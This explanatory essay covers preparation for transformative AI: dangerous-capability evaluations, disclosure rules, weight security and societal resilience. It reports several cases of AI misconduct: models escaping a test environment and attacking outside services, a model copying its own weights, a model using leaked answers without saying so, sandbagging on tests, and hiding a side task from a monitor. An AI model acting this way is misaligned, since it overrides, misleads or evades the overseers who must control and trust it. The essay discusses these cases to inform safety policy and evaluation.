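# Preparing for transformative AI: evaluations, transparency, security and defensive technology

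## The four kinds of preparation and the risks they address

Governments, AI companies and other organisations can prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Proposals for doing so tend to recommend the same four measures: testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, disclosing what developers know about them, protecting them from theft, and strengthening society's defences. These measures are mainly meant to address the dangers that people may use AI to do great harm and that AI systems may act against the intentions of those responsible for them.

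### The basic terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a good deal to judgement, Karnofsky added three more specific descriptions, any one of which is enough. One is an AI system that could, without human help, do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology that then drives such a transition. Another is a system that could do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that accounts for more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives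 such a transition. A system could fit one of these descriptions and still lack many human abilities, so the term is broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

The bar for transformative AI is high, and people often set it too low. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultants already talked about AI transforming business, and some compared it to electricity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places the kinds of effects visible at the time far below the standard set by the industrial revolution.

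A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. In late 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The set of frontier models changes quickly, and the leading models of early 2025 dropped out of it long ago.

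Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Most people use models without having the weights. Someone who uses Claude through an app, for example, sends requests to computers that Anthropic controls, so Anthropic can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close the account. Someone with a private copy of the weights would face none of these checks.

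Some developers release open-weight models, deliberately letting anyone download the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such models from open-source software, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data or attach restrictive licences. Open weights let researchers and small companies study a model and adapt it, for instance to languages that large developers neglect. They also let a user retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

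Misuse is harm that people cause with AI. The gravest kind of case would be a person with little training in biology using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, and developers already treat this as a real possibility. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

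Loss of control has a narrow and a wide sense. Bengio and colleagues use it only for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They treat this as a hypothetical scenario whose likelihood experts dispute. Policy writers often use the term for any harm that arises when AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a recent example of this wider sense. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published its own short investigation of the incident.

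The two risks can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control. But the harmful aim usually comes from a different source in each, and a safeguard against one may do little about the other. For example, closing the accounts of malicious customers would not have stopped the July incident.

### Four questions about a dangerous system

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that may be unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer does not know at first how good it is, because training produces abilities that nobody specified in advance. It has to find out by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, used to inform a decision about risk. Testers might give the model programs with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. They might also check whether it switches off monitoring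 software when that would help it finish a task, which tests tendency more than skill. Developers run most evaluations themselves, though outsiders take part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, a field where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

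If the tests show that the model is very good at hacking, software companies can hurry to repair their products and governments can warn power stations, but only if the developer shares the result. Transparency measures get such information to people outside the developer, and they take two legal forms. A transparency requirement obliges a developer to publish information about its models or how it handles risk. A reporting requirement obliges it to give information to a government body in confidence, which may suit a newly found hacking ability better than publication. Much of what outsiders want to know is less sensitive. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the documents that set out how they want their models to behave, which help outside researchers tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or intended.

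Information security here mostly means preventing theft of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues list possible attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could remove its safeguards and use it with no developer watching. The weights are hard to isolate because the model has to run on machines that answer requests from huge numbers of strangers, which CSET names as a central technical difficulty. Securing the weights also helps guard against loss of control, because a model could try to copy itself. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model files that they presented as its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity.

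All of this may fail, or may not apply because another company trains a model that is equally good at hacking and releases the weights. The outcome then depends on the world outside the laboratories. Defensive technology means tools that help people prevent or block attacks more than they help attackers, such as an AI system that finds and repairs holes in widely used software before anyone exploits them. Resilience is a broader term for society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. For a hospital, it could mean tested backups and staff who have practised working without computers. One standard proposal against biological misuse is for companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Much of this work would fall to people at hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers, who have no part in building AI models and may never learn which model was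 used in an attack.

These four measures do not address every risk from AI. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as lost jobs and the erosion of human autonomy. The measures aim mainly at severe harm from malicious use and malfunctions. Company policies show the same focus. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as CSET summarises it, concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. IFP adds the risk that power becomes concentrated because one company's internal models are far more capable than those the public can use. That company could gain great economic power, or a large advantage in a particular field such as hacking or persuasion. Transparency is directly relevant to this risk if the public learns who has access to which abilities. Resilience to cyberattacks is also relevant, though less obviously.

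### Preparing, aligning and restricting

Preparation differs from alignment, the technical work of making a model use its abilities in line with human intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that illustrates the difference. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, one that happened to fit the training. Alignment research tries to make the agent learn the right goal, or to correct it afterwards. Preparation leaves the agent as it is. An evaluation can reveal the mistake, a disclosure rule can require the developer to report it, and a defence outside the system can limit the damage. The *International AI Safety Report* defines defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying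 it.

The two kinds of work help each other. When an evaluation exposes a fault, alignment researchers can work on repairing it. Software that monitors a model while it runs could reasonably go under either heading.

Preparation also differs from restriction. A legislature could prohibit some AI research outright, or governments could sign a treaty against building frontier models. A milder restriction is licensing like that used for medicines, where a company may build a system only after proving it safe. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes preparation both from rules like these and from leaving the matter to the market. Preparation can include binding rules, such as a transparency law under which a developer may be fined for not complying, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to train its next model.

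Some proposals fall between preparation and restriction. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of some AI development, especially research that AI itself carries out. Building such tools is preparation, but using them to order a slowdown would be restriction. IFP would make the move from preparation to restriction conditional. Its version of pacing sets thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and gives developers that cross one incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or useful applications. If-then commitments are also conditional. They are promises or rules that require named safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, and a developer that lacks the safeguards may have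 to hold the model back.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on METR's scale, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, and stronger models have followed. AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that these agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run models. When Hong gave six leading models real work from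 Epoch AI, none met the standard for an employee. AI has improved so much at hacking that Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a decision that Epoch AI examined in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

### How the four came to stand together

Testing, disclosure and security were the first of the four kinds of preparation to appear together. In 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, tied test results to decisions about transparency and security. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their declaration identified frontier AI as a source of particular risk, and they commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety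 Commitments, promising to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies for managing such risks in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

These promises mostly covered what developers would do about their own models. When governments and think tanks drew up their own lists, they added plans for the rest of society. In 2025, CSET listed help with weight security, disclosure rules and better evaluations alongside emergency planning by the US Department of Homeland Security. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which makes no policy recommendations, discusses evaluations and company disclosure under risk management, covers the theft of model weights separately, and devotes a full section to societal resilience.

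By the middle of 2026, security had its own agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. It ranks the field's priorities based on interviews and an expert workshop, and covers cybersecurity in general as well as the protection of frontier systems. Later that year, IFP included all four measures in a package of 23, along with some that other lists leave out, such as tighter controls on chip exports and technology for checking whether countries keep to an AI agreement.

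## The argument for preparing before the risks are proven

Packages like IFP's ask governments to spend money and pass laws because of harms that mostly haven't happened yet. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

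### Acting too early and acting too late

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has held up much better. AI has already produced a similar case. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill.

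Removing rules too early can also lock in a mistake. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, although it had passed no federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the proposal by a vote of 99 to 1. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect Congress would have found such a ban very hard to undo.

Waiting has also failed before, especially when something grows exponentially. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that protective measures also take time to develop. A government that starts when a threat is plain may therefore finish too late. The paper also warns of a public backlash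 like the one that held back nuclear energy for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Rules made after a disaster are not necessarily better informed than rules made before it. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, observes that legislatures often do little for years and then a great deal right after a shock, as Congress did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Watney expects something similar with AI. If nobody has worked out good proposals by then, legislators will use whatever is available, including rules the industry has written for itself.

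### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock try to escape the dilemma by separating the ability to regulate from the decision to do so. They propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now, but collect information, hire experts, test models, help developers protect their secrets, and prefer flexible rules such as if-then commitments. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because, like the buyer of an option, the government pays something now so that it can choose later, when it knows more.

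The argument has four premises. Transformative AI may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will need some government oversight. The capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year premise, and Bullock (2026) loosened it to about 15 years in a shorter version of the argument. There is decent evidence for the original premise. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, though they have commercial reasons to sound confident. A simple forecasting model from METR predicts that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with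 23% for two human researchers. However, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in general progress as of August 2026. Automated AI research would also have to change the rest of the economy before it met the definition of transformative AI, and Watney notes that the need for real-world experiments could slow that down. The premise requires only that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 be hard to dismiss. The evidence supports that, although it does not establish that transformative AI will come by then.

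Even experts are uncertain about which safety practices help. Two or three years ago, Watney reports, the consensus among AI safety researchers was to include alignment research in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because the same papers can teach a model to evade the safeguards they describe. A law that required the earlier practice might now be doing harm.

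Such deep uncertainty also complicates Winter and Bullock's argument. They concede that choosing which experts to hire and which facts to collect depends on predictions too. Preparing to act later also helps only if the government learns something useful while it still has time to act. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, a government might have only weeks between clear evidence and serious harm. Good information would still help in that case, but a well-staffed office for drafting regulations might not.

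Winter and Bullock support their premise about oversight by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Even someone who thinks regulators held back nuclear power too much would not let private citizens buy nuclear bombs. But the comparison assumes that AI will be about as dangerous, which sceptics doubt, and bombs, unlike AI, have no everyday uses to protect. Winter and Bullock's more recent example, Claude Mythos Preview, is stronger. The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to everyone without warning.

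Watney offers a good counterexample to the claim that capacity takes years to build. Alarmed by the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a large education programme within a year. But NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an older aeronautics agency, and other responses to new technology were much slower. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, came eighteen years after Hiroshima.

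With AI, finding people is probably the slow part. Private employers can pay many times what governments do. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. Some technical work is slow as well. CSET warns that just developing the option to protect some model weights from hostile states could take years.

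These premises make a good case for starting now, but they don't show that any particular measure is cheap. Winter and Bullock's best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. The companies would also have had to produce the test results and security details to include. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea, though they asked for changes. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that independent audits would cost developers more.

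### How much preparation is worth paying for

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for some measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some good effect on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over.

CAISI is a convenient test case. IFP and Watney both recommend a budget of about $84 million a year. If one year's budget has a 5% chance of doing any good, that good must be worth 20 times the cost, or about $1.7 billion, for the country to break even. A thousandfold return would require about $1.7 trillion. When US agencies set safety rules, they value an average American life at around $10 million, so by that measure the lives of all 340 million or so Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion. CAISI would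 therefore break even if success lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in two million. The thousandfold return would require a reduction of about one in two thousand, which is a lot to expect from one small office.

So the argument works well for cheap measures, even with the boast about a thousandfold return removed. It doesn't support almost unlimited spending, because the first useful measures are likely to achieve more per dollar than the later ones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated where the spending should stop. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. How much of that to spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives this condition for the best share of income,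 s:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With the deliberately low figures of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

Jones then solved a fuller model with diminishing returns. In its central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in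 33% of them, mainly because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it.

These sums are enormous, but they have a limit, and they depend heavily on how effective the spending is, which Jones had to assume. If it were only a fifth as effective as in the central case, the right amount to spend would be zero. Current proposals are far below the limit. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than three thousand times the budget that IFP wants for CAISI.

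Preparation also takes scarce resources other than money. Watney expects a shortage of capable people to hold this work back more than a shortage of funds, and a government that uses its political capital on one bill has less for the next. The 95% example also assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. If a government collected developers' secrets and a foreign spy stole them, the harm would go far beyond the programme's budget.

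Winter and Bullock's argument for spending on preparation is in some tension with the rest of their essay. It relies on multiplying a small probability by an immense stake, yet they reject the similar argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss justifies restricting AI, partly because the possible benefits may be just as large. Their best defence is that society would give up only tax money to prepare, while a restriction might deprive it of the technology's benefits.

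### Five criteria for choosing measures

IFP offers a more practical way to choose. It wrote its criteria for the risks of automating AI research, but they suit preparation in general. A near-term policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
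4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

A properly funded CAISI does well by these standards. IFP's plan would give it 184 staff, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, recommended a similar budget of $50–100 million. Testing models for severe dangers doesn't stop anyone from using the AI that already exists, and the government would benefit from the expertise even if AI research never became fully automated. CAISI does slightly less well on the fourth criterion, since voluntary testing takes up the time of the companies that agree to it and spares those that refuse. How well it does on the fifth depends on how much power it gets. IFP would also let it place staff inside AI companies, sign contracts with them and inform export controls,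 and an office that close to the industry could come to favour particular firms.

A ban on new AI data centres, which IFP cites as an ill-considered response, fails most of the criteria. It would affect hospitals that want to use existing models as well as companies automating dangerous research. It would sacrifice a lot if the risks turned out to be small, and a country that adopted it alone would fall behind less cautious ones. The ban does well only on the fifth criterion, because forbidding construction doesn't require an elaborate new regulator.

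The criteria leave room for judgement, and IFP's own package doesn't fully meet them. Its tighter chip export controls, for instance, are likely to slow the spread of AI in China. The second and third criteria also make almost any broad restriction look bad, so people who think the danger already justifies licensing or a halt would not accept them as neutral tests.

### What the published packages contain

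Six packages show how far the proposals agree. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is mostly a programme for faster development, new data centres and exports, but it includes several preparatory measures. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* builds on it, and aims to make the government more aware of AI risks, quicker to make policy and better at responding to incidents. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework modelled on state safety laws, a stronger CAISI, and a government-wide resilience plan.

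| Package | Evaluations | Transparency | Security of models | Defence and resilience | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and Bullock | Government testing; support for independent testers | Publication, confidential reports, whistleblower protection | Voluntary federal standards, tied to grants and contracts | No specific measure | Congress, federal agencies, EU institutions |
| IFP | More money and staff for CAISI | Disclosure laws, incident reports, voluntary publication | Guidelines tried out in a government facility | Investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Congress, White House, federal agencies, developers |
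| CNAS | CAISI as lead; a plan for compulsory tests if voluntary ones fail | Whistleblower law; a plan for compulsory information sharing | No specific measure | Contingency plans, joint exercises, incident reviews | Congress, White House offices, CAISI, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| CSET | Tests with classified data; access for outside researchers | Public disclosure, a confidential channel, whistleblower protection | Government intelligence and security expertise | Emergency planning | Congress, CAISI, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies, research funders |
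| White House | CAISI tests for national security risks | No general disclosure duty for developers | Help for developers against theft; high-security data centres | Incident response, infrastructure security, screening of DNA orders | Federal agencies, often with Commerce in the lead |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI | National framework modelled on state laws | Not one of its three parts | Resilience plan across government | US federal government |

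All six give CAISI an important role, even though their authors hold very different views on regulation. This agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, because IFP's transparency proposals draw on CSET's work and CNAS starts from the White House plan. It also hasn't led to much action. Winter and Bullock note that hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing, yet a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal evaluation programme never had a serious chance of passing. Watney blames inertia and a lack of political attention for CAISI's small budget.

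The packages differ more over disclosure. The White House plan places no general duty on developers to disclose what they know, while CNAS would prepare such a duty in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate. Nearly all the work in the table also falls to the US federal government. That makes sense for overseeing American developers, but it gives little guidance to other countries, which would face many of the same attacks.

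### Whether markets and existing law are enough

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer defend "permissionless innovation", under which companies may build what they like while governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They can cite the history of nuclear power. Winter and Bullock themselves accept that excessive regulation of it has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview also supports the libertarian case, because no law required it.

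But that outcome depended on one company's choice, and a competitor might have chosen differently. An industry group can write an excellent standard but have no legal power over a firm that ignores it. Fear of lawsuits gives developers some reason to be careful, though Winter and Bullock doubt that current liability law gives them enough. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, and the damage from an engineered pandemic could easily exceed that. Existing disclosure laws also have gaps, and according to IFP, neither California's nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' escape from a test environment in July.

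Some critics of government regulation propose private regulators instead. In the schemes of Dean Ball and of Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, these regulators would compete to supervise AI companies. A government office would still have to license them and remove the bad ones, so it would need much of the expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire. Bullock adds that companies may themselves come to value a competent regulator. If the public suddenly demands action, a government that doesn't understand AI may write a very broad rule where an informed one could write a narrow rule. The libertarian examples are strong evidence against writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has built yet, but much weaker evidence against testing those machines once they exist and reporting the results to a government office.

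### Whether governments would misuse the capacity

A government with more power over AI might use it too soon, or to punish its opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their list, although such powers were for years a central interest of people working on AI governance. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, still unresolved when they wrote in April 2026. In their view, the government appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to do some of the same things, such as forcing a developer to change a dangerous model.

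They reply that their measures carry little coercive power, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies involved. The second point is weak, because in the United States they would rely on Congress and the White House to do this, and in the Anthropic dispute the pressure came from the executive branch itself. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator that has long dealt with technology companies, at will. A reader responding to Bullock's article argued that this makes it very difficult to build an expert staff in such an agency.

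Testing can also serve political ends. Under the White House plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Caleb Withers warned in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that what counts as such bias can depend on who is judging. The plan also has CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Checking for foreign propaganda is a reasonable job for a government, but an office that can do it could use similar methods to look for domestic opinions the president dislikes.

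However, keeping the government ignorant would not remove the danger. In the Anthropic dispute, officials used or threatened to use powers they already had. Watney would instead spread expertise among several institutions, including a Congress better able to oversee the executive's use of AI, independent auditors, and a body that investigates AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Winter and Bullock suggest a law under which officials may use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. The risk of abuse also varies widely between measures. Paying for a hospital's backup systems gives a government almost no power over an AI developer. Confidential reports give it more, and having government staff work inside the company gives it more still, so those arrangements need the closest outside supervision.

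## Evaluations: finding out what a system can do

An ordinary AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and people mostly use it to compare models. A risk evaluation starts from a particular harm and informs a decision, such as whether to release a model or how heavily to guard it. The same questions can serve both purposes. For example, LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, interests both drug companies and people worried about biological weapons.

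An ability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get the most out of it. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that has AI with a group that has only ordinary resources such as the internet. A test of tendencies measures what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a tendency test of whether the model would tell the user where its answer came from. The model had to fix software on a computer that already contained the solution, for example in a newer release of the same program. It used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time.

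A model's abilities are the main thing to test when assessing the risk of misuse, because the human user supplies the harmful intention. To assess the risk of loss of control, testers also need to know the model's tendencies, which are hard to sample because a model may behave well in thousands of situations and badly in the next. Anthropic had other AI models run about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1, covering about 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored its behaviour. Most of the sessions were in English, and few were very long. The scores are mainly useful for comparing one model with another, because the mix of scenarios differs from that in real use.

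### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, show how the parts of an evaluation fit together. The company began with two threat models, or descriptions of how harm could occur. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the AI model to make a known weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team uses it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few specialists in the world who could help. Each threat model corresponds to a capability threshold in the company's policy.

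Nobody can test these threats directly, so the testers used substitute tasks. For known weapons, the model had to complete two long virology planning tasks, answer difficult virology questions with images, and design DNA fragments that might get past DNA suppliers' screening.

The next step was elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses a dangerous question gets a low score even if it could answer it correctly. Anthropic therefore took many of these scores from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but the company thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

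The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two planning tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse on the DNA task, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But that result is not very reassuring, because the automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

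To assess the risk of new weapons, the company relied more on people. Experts used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. No expert gave it a 4. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists spent 16 hours using the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

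Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons and apply the corresponding safeguards. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, citing its lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. That conclusion is a reasonable reading of the ratings, but it depends heavily on a small panel whose chemists disagreed sharply. The crop exercise also raises some doubt, since the generalists nearly matched the specialists.

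### Why a test gives only a lower bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. If a model breaks into a test computer, testers know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with their instructions, their tools and the time they allowed. In the paper's best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type on a hacking benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

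That model was old, and current agents come with many of the tools it lacked. Barnett and Thiergart thought elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to act as agents. But elicitation still makes a large difference. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task on a real computer without alerting a monitor. An automated search for better instructions markedly raised the success rates of Mythos 5.1 and nearly every model it was compared with.

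A failure is still evidence, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has some dangerous ability, and let d be the chance that the tests would reveal the ability if the model had it. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has it anyway is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the tests would catch the ability 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart argue, in effect, that nobody has a principled way to determine how likely the tests are to catch an ability. Testers could estimate this by hiding an ability in a model and seeing how often a separate team finds it, but that method would work only for abilities that somebody had thought of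 hiding.

The difficulty is less serious for misuse, because testers only have to draw out dangerous abilities better than attackers can. Their advantages include access to versions of the model that don't refuse and the freedom to retrain it. They lose most of these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A hostile state with large resources and classified expertise may also far outperform the testers. Still, if a good team fails to get help with a weapon, that is useful evidence about what an amateur could do with the same model.

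Loss of control is harder to rule out. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had found, or deliberately do badly on a test. Testing after training may also be too late. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment.

Developers try to leave a safety margin by testing for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. A model that can't find simple software flaws, for example, presumably can't find very subtle ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a single improvement might produce both abilities at once, or that the dangerous one might arrive before the next round of tests. The objection is sound. The margin still has some value, but developers should test more often when progress is fast and shouldn't assume that a reassuring result will stay valid for long.

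A developer's claim that a model is safe should come with a description of how hard testers tried to show otherwise. No test supports a claim as strong as "Our model cannot help make a weapon." A developer could more defensibly say that a certain number of specialists, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, failed to get a workable plan in a certain number of hours. Readers could then judge whether a real attacker would try harder.

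### Limit evals

Easy tests are useful as long as models fail them, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses will not guide anyone through making one. Once models pass, these tests can't show whether they are dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests preparing for this stage by describing "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon.

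Such a test would be slow and expensive, so a developer might rarely run it. Writing it down still helps testers design cheaper ones. If guiding an amateur requires spotting a contaminated cell culture, testers can check that skill alone, and a model that lacks it would presumably fail the full test. Writing down the full test also makes vague thresholds more precise. Company policies at the time used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people could interpret very differently.

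A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in practice, since a controlled test leaves out some real obstacles. But no practical test could then show that it was harmless. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability and adopt suitable safeguards, even if they are costly. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which seems right for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people but would be harder to justify for a minor harm.

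### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

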